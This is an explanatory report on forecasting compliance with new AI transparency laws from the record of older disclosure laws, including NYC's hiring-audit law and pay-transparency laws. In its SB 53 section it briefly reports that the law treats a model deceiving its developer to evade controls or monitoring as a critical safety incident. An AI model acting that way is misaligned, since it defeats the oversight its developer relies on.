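# Predicting compliance with AI transparency laws from the record of other disclosure laws

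## What disclosure laws require, and what the new AI laws ask for

A disclosure mandate is a law that requires an organization to publish information or report it to an authority. Such laws are why food packets list ingredients and listed companies publish accounts. Legislatures often choose disclosure when they want outsiders to be able to judge an activity but do not yet know, or cannot agree on, what to forbid. Legislatures are in roughly that position with artificial intelligence. California, New York State, Illinois, New York City and the European Union have all passed laws that require AI developers or users to publish documents, and several of these laws also require developers to report serious incidents to the government.

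The AI laws are too new to show whether companies will obey them. The oldest has applied since 2023, and two of the American ones do not start until January 2027. Older disclosure laws, on pay, medical research, hospital prices or workplace accidents, have a much longer record, and researchers have counted how many covered organizations (those the law binds) complied. A forecast for the AI laws has to start from that record, and it requires knowing which features of a disclosure law affect compliance and which of those features each AI law has.

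### Duties to publish and duties to report

Most disclosure mandates contain one of two duties, and they behave so differently that a forecaster should never pool them.

A publication duty requires an organization to publish or file a document by a known date or together with a known act. A common example is an employer's duty to include a salary range in a job advert. Anyone who reads the advert can see whether the range is there.

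An incident-reporting duty starts with an event, and the organization is usually the first to know about it. American employers, for example, must tell the federal workplace safety agency within eight hours when a worker dies in an accident on the job. If an employer doesn't report a death, there is no blank space for a reader to notice. The agency can't know that a report is missing until it learns of the death some other way, from a relative, a hospital or a newspaper.

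This difference also affects how researchers can measure compliance. For a publication duty, they can list the covered organizations and calculate the share that published the required documents. For an incident-reporting duty, they know how many reports were filed but not how many incidents occurred, so a year with no reports can mean that there were no incidents or that organizations did not report them.

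California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, contains both a duty to publish and a duty to report incidents. It covers frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model, so the trigger for publication is a public event. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

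The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the act limits that term to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The only category that applies before any harm has happened is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer's own staff are the first to judge whether the risk has "materially increased".

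### Who checks, and who can punish

A regulator with its own staff and powers, an attorney general suing in court, or private plaintiffs may enforce a disclosure law. Private suits can matter a great deal where each violation is easy to prove, since lawyers then go looking for violations. The frontier AI laws mostly rule out such suits. Only the California attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalty (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*), and New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits. California does let employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a violation, and recover attorney's fees. This gives no one outside the company a claim over a missing document, but it makes it a little safer for those employees to report one.

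A cure period gives a violator time to correct a violation without paying a fine. Under New York City's salary-range law, an employer that fixes its first violation within 30 days pays nothing. None of the three state frontier laws has a cure period, so a developer that publishes late has broken the law and can be fined.

Authorities also differ in whether they act only when someone complains (complaint-driven enforcement) or check the covered organizations without waiting for a complaint (proactive checking). SB 53 leans heavily towards complaint-driven enforcement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

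The objection holds for incident reports and for the truth of what developers publish. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports that developers send and may review those from the public, but the act gives no one the power to inspect a developer or order an audit. The objection is much weaker for whether a document exists, because journalists, rival companies and safety researchers can check a website on the day a model comes out, and there are few frontier developers to check.

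Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 more favorably in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement it. They write that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies claim. As of 2026, most of the system for verifying those claims still has to be built. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

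### What silence costs a company

A simple inequality shows how these features affect a company's decision. A company that acts on cost alone discloses when

C + H < p × F + p × R

C is the cost of preparing the disclosure. H is the harm from what it reveals, such as a lost customer, an embarrassed executive, or a clue for a competitor or a plaintiff. On the other side, p is the detection probability, the chance that someone finds the violation and an authority acts on it, and F is the size of the penalty, so pF is the expected penalty. R is the reputational loss from being caught, including the damage when the hidden information comes out. It must also be multiplied by the chance of being caught.

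Suppose, using invented figures, that a violation carries a $1 million penalty and has a 5% chance of being detected, so the expected penalty is $50,000. If the document costs $20,000 to prepare and its contents would do the company $60,000 of harm, disclosure costs $80,000. A company that cares only about the fine stays silent and expects to save $30,000. If getting caught would also cost it $1 million in reputation, the expected cost of silence rises to $100,000 and the company publishes. With the reputational loss included, disclosure costs less than silence whenever the detection probability is above 4%.

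Doubling the fine or doubling the detection probability raises the expected penalty by the same amount, but raising the detection probability is often easier. A statute usually caps the fine, and only a legislature can raise the cap, whereas an authority can often raise the detection probability by assigning two people to check websites. If a cure period lets a company caught for the first time publish late and pay nothing, its expected penalty for waiting is close to zero, however large the statutory fine.

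If reporting an incident would cost the developer $10 million in lost business and legal trouble, and the probability of detection is 5%, reporting is cheaper only when the penalty and reputational loss together exceed $200 million. A $1 million fine would have little effect on that calculation, so if developers do report such incidents, it will be for other reasons.

Few companies make this calculation. Many comply because their lawyers tell them to, and some break a law they have never heard of. R is also nearly impossible to measure in advance, so it is tempting to choose whatever value makes a forecast fit. The inequality is still useful for comparing laws, since p and F can at least be estimated from a statute and its enforcement record.

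Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own published safety framework. Each specific promise in the framework therefore adds a way to incur a penalty, which raises H. The easiest way to lower H is to publish on time and promise little. This incentive is likely to affect what the documents contain more than whether developers publish them.

### The AI laws as they stand in December 2026

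As of September 2026, Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. It also describes an emerging consensus among lawmakers elsewhere that developers should have to write and publish safety frameworks. The laws below are those with disclosure duties clear enough to forecast compliance.

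| Law | Duty | Who must comply | Start date | Enforcer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model; incident report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); the framework only from those with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general only | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
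| California AB 2013 | Documentation of training data on the developer's website | Developers of generative AI available to Californians, of any size | 1 January 2026 | No enforcer named in the law | None of its own |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit of hiring software, a published summary, notice to candidates | Employers and employment agencies that use such software for jobs in the city | Enforcement since 5 July 2023 | City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | Up to $500 for a first violation, then $500 to $1,500 each; every day of use counts |
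| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours (24 if life is at risk); ownership statement filed with the state | As SB 53; the ownership statement only from large developers | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general; a state office for the ownership statement | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit | As New York; the audit only from large developers | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Attorney general; a state agency for the ownership statement | As New York |
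| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content; for the most powerful models, reports of serious incidents | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 | European Commission, through its AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
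| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people when they are dealing with AI; marking AI-generated content; labelling deepfakes | Providers and professional users of such systems | 2 August 2026, with a later date for marking by systems already on the market | Mainly national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

**California.** SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short transparency report for each new model, giving the developer's website, a way to make contact, the release date, the languages and output types, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large frontier developer, one whose revenue (with its affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also publish a framework covering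 ten topics, from risk thresholds to the security of model weights, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. A system card, the long document that many developers already release with a model, counts as the report if it contains the required items, which keeps C low for companies that published system cards before the law.

However, the fine applies only to large developers. A startup with less than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold has duties under the act but faces no civil penalty for ignoring them. For large developers, the maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

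Much of what California collects will not be public. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as are the summaries that large developers must submit about risks from using their own models internally. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. That report will give forecasters totals at best, and it won't show which developers failed to report. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the character and justification of each redaction as far as those concerns permit.

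Under AB 2013, the developer of any generative AI system released since the start of 2022 must post documentation about its training data before making the system, or a substantial modification of it, publicly available to Californians. This summary comes from the digest of existing law in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. AB 2013 has no threshold for revenue or computing power, so it covers far more companies than SB 53 does. It sets no penalty of its own, but public prosecutors could probably seek up to $2,500 per violation under California's general Unfair Competition Law. At a 5% detection probability, the expected penalty would be at most $125, unless a court counted every user as a separate violation.

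**New York City.** Local Law 144 is the oldest of the group and the only one aimed mainly at the users of AI. An employer that relies on automated software to screen job candidates must commission an independent bias audit no more than a year before using it, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance. The fines are small but accumulate daily. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 364, or $546,500. With a 5% chance of having to pay that, the expected penalty is about $27,000. The law has also produced the first compliance counts for any AI disclosure mandate, which depend heavily on which employers are considered covered.

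**New York State.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most definitions in the New York State Senate's text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, match California's word for word, but the differences matter for compliance. The framework must describe "in detail" how a developer handles the ten topics, while California's must only describe how the developer approaches them. The 72-hour reporting clock starts once the developer has determined that an incident occurred or has learned enough to reasonably believe that one did. This leaves developers less room to wait for certainty than in California, where the clock starts on "discovering" an incident.

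A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. It can also impose the $1,000-a-day penalty after notice and a hearing, without waiting for the attorney general to sue. Filing costs little, the statement reveals little, and anyone who reads the list can see a missing name. In terms of the inequality, C and H are small and p is close to one, so this filing is the most likely of the new duties to get full compliance.

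**Illinois.** *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, and that it is the first state law to require independent yearly audits of frontier developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) requires that auditors get access to unredacted material. The developer may pay them but may not tie the payment to the result, and neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. None of the other state laws puts an outsider inside the company to look for violations, so this clause raises the probability of detection more than any fine does.

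The Illinois act sets a date of 1 January 2028 for the framework and the audit. Its sections on transparency reports and incident reports give no date, so the natural reading is that both apply when the act takes effect, on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary written before the governor signed, instead lists transparency reports and 72-hour incident reports under the 2028 date. A forecast of whether a developer will report an incident to Illinois in 2027 therefore depends first on which reading the state's emergency management agency follows.

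Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers release frontier models everywhere. If so, one missing transparency report in 2027 could violate all three laws and cost a large developer up to $3 million for a first offence. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty would then be $150,000. Detection in one state would hardly be independent of detection in the others, because the same journalist's article could alert all three attorneys general.

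Federal action could change the effect of the state laws before the forecasts come due. All three let a developer meet certain duties by following a federal standard that the state has accepted as equivalent. This covers only incident reporting in California and New York, but the whole act in Illinois if the federal standard also requires comparable audits. A federal law could also override the state laws entirely. California's requirements could instead become stricter. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, reports that on 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom proposed mandatory third-party oversight, baseline safety standards and emergency shutdown powers for the state. The proposal is not yet binding. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, is more favorable to the existing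 design and treats mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

**The European Union.** Under the AI Act, a provider with €10 billion in turnover could be fined 3% of it, or €300 million. At the same 5% detection probability, the expected penalty is €15 million, hundreds of times the equivalent figure for a single violation of SB 53. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. F was effectively zero for that first year, so what companies published then is weak evidence of how they will act under threat of a fine.

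The timetable for Article 50 has also changed. Its duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving generative systems already on the market until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks to their output. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed on a compromise that brought this deadline forward to 2 December 2026. The amended regulation in the EU's Official Journal is a more reliable source for the date than published timelines, many of which still show one of the old dates.

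## Deciding what counts as compliance

A forecaster has to decide what counts as compliance, in addition to identifying the duty and its start date. The answer to "Will developers comply with SB 53 in 2027?" depends on which companies count as developers, whether a late report or one with two missing items counts, and whether the forecaster is counting companies or reports. Two people could agree on everything that will happen and still put the compliance rate at 90% and 40%. Researchers who measured compliance with older laws had to make the same choices and did not all make them the same way, so a forecaster has to settle them before using any of those rates.

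The compliance rate depends on whether it counts organizations or documents. Suppose a law requires a report for each model and covers five developers. Four release three models each and publish every report, while the fifth releases twelve models and publishes nothing. The compliance rate is then 80% of developers but only 50% of required reports. The rate per organization is better for studying whether companies obey, and the rate per document for studying how much the public gets to see. With only five developers, one refusal also changes the rate per organization by 20 percentage points.

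Compliance can also be measured at three levels. A disclosure is published if the organization disclosed something on time, complete if it includes every item the law requires, and accurate if what it says is true. A document should count at one level only if it has passed the levels below, so the compliance rate can't rise from one level to the next. Each level is harder to check than the one before. Anyone with a browser can see whether a document exists, but judging completeness requires comparing it with the statute, and judging accuracy usually requires the organization's own records. Because counting documents is so much easier, a rate quoted without explanation is probably for the published level.

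The measured compliance rate also depends on the date of the count. A count on the day a law takes effect will miss organizations that comply a month late, and a count a year later may include documents published only after a journalist asked about them. Yearly duties need a separate count for each year.

### A law with no list of who it covers

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of hiring software, shows how much these choices can change a compliance rate. The City Council passed it in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, postponed the start twice and issued final rules in April 2023, three months before enforcement began.

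Those rules apply to hiring software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore run identical software and only one may be covered, depending on how their recruiters use the scores. Outsiders can't see how the scores are used, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. The city has no list of covered employers and no central collection of their audits. Compliance is easier to measure for data brokers that have registered with California, because a list of them exists, or for salary-range rules for job adverts.

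For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tried to measure compliance from the outside about four months after enforcement began. They listed employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, added the country's top 100 internship providers and some employers from a pilot search, dropped those far from New York, and drew 391 at random from the remaining 511. After an hour's training, 155 Cornell students searched each company's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes, as a determined job seeker might. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask for corrections.

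They found 18 employers with an audit report and 13 with a notice telling candidates about the software; 11 had both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had an audit report and 12 had a notice.

These low numbers don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document. Some are innocent, such as using no software the law covers or sending notices by email. Others are violations, such as never having heard of the law, using the software while still looking for an auditor, or paying for an audit and then keeping it private. An employer may also have posted its audit on a page that nobody finds, which probably breaks the rule that the summary be "clear and conspicuous". Finally, an employer may have decided that its software falls outside the rules, and whether it is complying depends on whether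 that is correct. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can't tell whether an employer is obeying the law.

### Calculating bounds when the denominator is unknown

A forecaster can still get something out of the count. If s is the share of the 391 employers that the law covers, and all 18 that published a report are covered, then

compliance rate = 18 / (391 × s)

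If the law covers all 391 employers, the 18 that published put the compliance rate at 4.6%. If it covers a fifth of them, about 78, the rate is 23%. The fifth is an assumption, since Wright and colleagues found no reliable figure for how many employers use such software. If the law covers only the 18 that published, the rate is 100%. The count alone is therefore consistent with any rate from 4.6% to 100%.

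The employers' emails give a rough estimate of s, the share of the sample that the law covers. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 wrote that the law did not apply to them. If the other three were covered and the replies are typical, the law covers about 12% of the sample, or 45 employers, and the compliance rate is 40%. That rate is generous to employers because it relies on their own opinions of whether they had to comply, and they had a reason to decide that they didn't.

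The numerator, 18, may be too low or too high. Two of the 26 employers that replied supplied audit reports that the students had missed. If the 365 that did not reply had missed reports at the same rate, there would be about 28 more. The actual number of additional reports is probably lower, since employers with a report to show had more reason to reply. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool, so some of the 18 may not belong in the calculation.

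The researchers' sampling method pushes the rate up. Their pilot search, a month after the law took effect, had found audit reports from 14 employers, and they added those employers to the list they sampled from. A random draw of 391 from the 511 employers on the list would be expected to include about 11 of those 14. Some would have been on the list anyway as recruiters of Cornell graduates, but more than half of the 18 employers found with audit reports may be ones already known to have published. Among the other employers, the rate would be closer to 2%, assuming the law covers all of them. The sample also leans towards the professional jobs that Cornell graduates take, and Wright and colleagues warn that employers elsewhere in the job market may behave differently.

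### What the published audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined the quality of the audits employers had published. Over more than a year, six researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or types of job. The reports came from 31 organizations, some of them software vendors, which the law doesn't bind. Dividing the 44 reports by the number of employers would therefore mix units and count organizations with no duty to publish.

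The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They cite an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The compliance rate could still be higher than 2%, because much of that software only stores applications, and the law covers it only where it scores or sorts people and the employer relies on the result.

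The researchers found 25 audit reports for 2023, but only 13 were followed by a report for 2024. Some employers may have stopped using the software, in which case they didn't need a new audit. A late count can also miss earlier compliance, because some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that of 25 companies on a public tracker, two later took their audits down.

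Completeness was much worse. The law requires the published summary to give the date the employer first used the tool, and Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date in 86% of the audits, so at most 14% were complete.

Accuracy is harder to judge. The central number in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. No ratio can exceed 1 under this formula, yet 54% of the audits had at least one that did, because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Some audits also contained numbers that had little to do with hiring. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and one auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores.

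Missing data was a bigger problem than bad arithmetic. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that in the example above another 50 people, all women, applied without stating their sex. If none of them was selected, the women's selection rate would fall to 40 in 150 and their impact ratio to 0.53. If all of them were selected, the ratio would rise to 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This was under the extreme assumption that every unknown applicant belonged to the group in question. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

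American agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so an employer that publishes one gives plaintiffs evidence, which raises H in the inequality. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers held back their worst results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports they collected were below 0.8, and one employer had withdrawn a report with low ratios for two groups before the study began. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The later collection weakens this argument somewhat, since 53% of its audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, though none of those low ratios came from a simple comparison of men and women.

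The table puts the results side by side. All of them describe the same law in its first 16 months.

| What counts as compliance | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Employer posted an audit report, if the law covers all 391 (Wright and colleagues) | 18 of 391 | 4.6% |
| The same, only employers advertising jobs in the city | 14 of 267 | 5.2% |
| Employer posted both a report and a notice, if the law covers all 391 | 11 of 391 | 2.8% |
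| Employer posted an audit report, if the law covers a fifth | 18 of about 78 | 23% |
| Audit report from 2023 has a successor in 2024 (Gerchick and colleagues) | 13 of 25 | 52% |
| Audit gives the date of first use | about 16 of 116 | 14% |

### What the city agency noticed

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review in December 2025 of how the city agency had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The agency had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These involved matters such as audit quality, auditor independence and public posting. One company could account for several, so the 17 may come from fewer than 17 companies.

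The comparison is a rare direct measurement of part of the detection probability. For an employer to pay a fine, the agency must look at it, notice the violation and then act, so

p = P(look) × P(notice, having looked) × P(act, having noticed)

If all 17 possible violations are real and the agency's single finding is among them, the middle term is 1 in 17, or about 6%. If only half are real, it is about 12%. DLA Piper reports that the agency judged possible violations without following its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office.

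Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies the agency checked came from lists, compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), of employers that had already published audits. An employer that had published nothing was on neither list, so it had little reason to fear enforcement unless someone complained.

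The agency received only two complaints about hiring software during the audit period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), a local news article that the site labels as AI-assisted. If the law covers a fifth of the employers in the Cornell sample, about 60 of them were silently breaking it. Even if both complaints had been about those 60 and had led to fines, the probability of detection over two years would have been about 3%. The city has far more employers than the sample, so the true probability must have been much lower. If it was 0.3%, the expected penalty for a full year's use is at most about $1,600, compared with the $27,000 calculated earlier.

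The complaints system partly explains why the agency received so few complaints. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, and 75% of them never reached the agency. The hotline told one caller to send the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The percentage is based on only 12 calls, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, so the real rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. But lost calls can't fully explain the low number, because even if three quarters of genuine complaints were also lost, applicants would have made only about eight in two years. By comparison, another city agency had received 61 claims under the city's salary-range law by December 2024, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Number of complaints received regarding noncompliance with wage transparency laws* (2024).

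A more basic problem is that complaint-driven enforcement works badly when the people who are supposed to complain can't see the violation. Rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, let alone how much weight a recruiter gave the score. The trained students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average in searches that often turned up nothing.

### What the city has done since

The agency had always been reluctant to take on the job. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described its approach as "education-first" and said it had received few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

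Timko and Schmidt report that the agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, help from the city's technology office and monitoring of the yearly audits. But it declined to look into why so few people complain, create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the possible violations that the Comptroller's staff had found. These refusals matter most for a forecast, because employers that disclose nothing would face little more risk of enforcement than before.

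Sources disagree about whether the agency may investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to do so, while Timko and Schmidt, summarizing the Comptroller's audit, treat proactive enforcement as allowed but rarely used. If the Comptroller's reading is right, a commissioner could make detection more likely without new legislation.

New York City now has a commissioner who might enforce its law on automated hiring tools more actively. Sam Levine, previously head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection around the start of 2026. By November the agency had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm advises clients to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's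 *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

None of this had yet produced a well-known case under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025, and Timko and Schmidt describe such actions as rare, though a case may have been settled quietly. In May 2026, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office inside the agency. The office would have an online complaints portal but could only recommend penalties. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

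The counts from 2023 and 2024 therefore describe a law with almost no enforcement, and a forecaster should use them that way. If someone repeats the Cornell exercise in 2027 and finds many more audits, stricter enforcement could explain the increase, but so could wider use of AI in hiring, which would raise the number of covered employers even if the compliance rate stayed flat.

### Checking a published compliance figure

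- Who is in the denominator, and who decided that they were covered? If the number is a guess, recalculate the rate with half and with double the guess.
- Does the numerator include anyone the law doesn't bind, like the software vendors among the 44 reports?
- Is the rate per organization or per document?
- Which level did the researchers check? If only "published", expect the share of complete documents to be lower, perhaps very much lower.
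- On what date did they count, and did they save copies?
- How did they choose the organizations? A sample drawn from known publishers, like the city agency's 32 companies, can't reveal how many others stayed silent.
- How hard did they look? A 30-minute search and a search lasting hundreds of hours will produce different numbers for the same law.
- Who produced the figure, and what do they sell? Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carried out a fifth of the audits in the 44 reports and gains customers when employers fear the city. DLA Piper sells legal advice, and its account of the Comptroller's audit mentions the promises the agency made but omits the recommendations it declined. Two of the six researchers behind *Auditing the Audits* work for the ACLU, which wants stronger rules on hiring software. The city agency has an interest as well. While the Comptroller was grading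 its work, it replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

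## Pay-transparency laws: how many employers comply and how the rest respond

Laws that require a salary range in job adverts cover most employers, so they avoid the coverage problem of New York City's law on hiring software. Several companies collect adverts from thousands of websites, which lets researchers count how many showed pay before and after a law took effect. Colorado's law, which took effect on 1 January 2021, was the first in the United States to require pay in every advert. About a dozen states had followed by January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *How Colorado's Salary Laws Sparked a Global Push for Open Pay* (2026).

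The rates in the American record are shares of adverts, except where an employer count is mentioned. They measure only whether an advert contains a pay figure. Colorado also requires a general description of benefits, so the share of complete adverts there may be lower.

### Colorado before and after

Arnold, Quach and Taska (2025), in *The Impact of Pay Transparency in Job Postings on the Labor Market*, used job adverts from Lightcast, a data company that gathers them from more than 45,000 websites. In 2020, about 35% of Colorado adverts included pay information. The share jumped to around 50% as soon as the state's pay-transparency law took effect and reached almost 70% a year later.

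Those figures alone don't show that the law caused the rise, since employers might have become more open in 2021 anyway. The economists therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in places that had no such law:

effect = (Colorado after − Colorado before) − (other states after − other states before)

If the share rose by 35 points in Colorado and by 5 points elsewhere, the design would credit the law with 30 points.

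Arnold and colleagues estimated this difference for each month relative to December 2020, with two restrictions that the formula doesn't show. They compared each employer with itself over time, using its adverts for the same occupation in the same county. They also compared each occupation only with the same occupation in other states in the same month. Otherwise, if software adverts were becoming more open about pay everywhere and Colorado had a lot of them, the estimated effect of the law would include that trend.

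The method is valid only if Colorado would have followed the same path as the other states without the law. Nobody can check this directly, but Colorado's trend matched theirs during 2020 and diverged in January 2021. The effect was about 14 points that month and grew to around 30 points over the year, so a count of adverts that January would have shown only about half of the law's eventual effect.

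The 30-point figure may be too low. A national employer that adds pay to its Colorado adverts may do the same everywhere, which would raise the share of adverts with pay in the comparison states and make the law's effect look smaller. *Pay transparency in job postings* (Hogan, Narayan and Nunn, 2024), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that between 2019 and 2023 this share rose by more than 50 points in each of the four states that had a law in force, and by 27 points in the rest of the country. Some of the 27-point rise may be a side effect of the laws, though candidates were also in a strong position in those years, which gave employers a reason to advertise their pay.

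### The take-up rate

The take-up rate is the share of those silent before a law who disclose after it. For Colorado, with adverts standing in for employers,

take-up rate = (70 − 35) / (100 − 35) = 35 / 65 = 54%

This attributes the whole rise to the law. An effect of 30 points implies that about 40% of adverts would have shown pay in late 2021 without the law. The take-up rate is then 50%, because the law added pay to 30 of every 60 adverts that would otherwise have omitted it. Arnold and colleagues also measure take-up more directly. Among Colorado employers that had shown pay in almost none of their adverts in 2020, the share of adverts showing pay rose by 40 points in 2021. That figure averages the whole year, including the first months, when take-up was slow.

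The take-up rate is a better starting point for a forecast than the raw 70%, because half of the adverts in that 70% showed pay before any law required it. Suppose another state passes the same law when only 10% of its adverts show pay. With a take-up rate of 54%, the share would rise to 10 + 0.54 × 90, or about 59%. If 80% already showed pay, it would rise to about 91%. A forecast of 70%, copied from Colorado, would be 11 points too high in the first case and 21 points too low in the second. Similarly, if a law covers five companies and four already publish, compliance is 80% before anyone changes their behavior, and only the fifth company's response is left to forecast.

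Other data sets can be used as a check. In a preliminary draft, *The Effects of Pay Transparency on Posted and Realized Wages*, Feng (2023) studied the Colorado law using adverts taken only from companies' own websites, where pay appeared much less often. Fewer than 10% of Colorado adverts showed pay before 2021, and about 65% did by the end of 2022. In the other states the share rose to 20%. Hatton, McKeever and Nitschke (2024), in *Pay Transparency is the Law. Is It Being Broken?*, report for Lightcast that the share in New York City rose from 16% to 56% immediately after its law took effect in November 2022. Indeed Hiring Lab (2024), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that the share of Indeed's adverts showing pay in the Honolulu area rose from 51.7% to 80.5% in the year to September 2024, during which Hawaii's law took effect, and that the share in New York State had reached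 97.7%. Its earlier count put New York State at 61% in August 2023, a month before the state's own law took effect.

| Place and data | Before | After | Take-up rate | Take-up rate with the trend elsewhere removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Lightcast, 2020 to late 2021 | 35% | almost 70% | 54% | 50% |
| Colorado, company websites, 2020 to end of 2022 (Feng) | 10% | 65% | 61% | 56% |
| New York City, Lightcast, immediately after the law | 16% | 56% | 48% | about the same |
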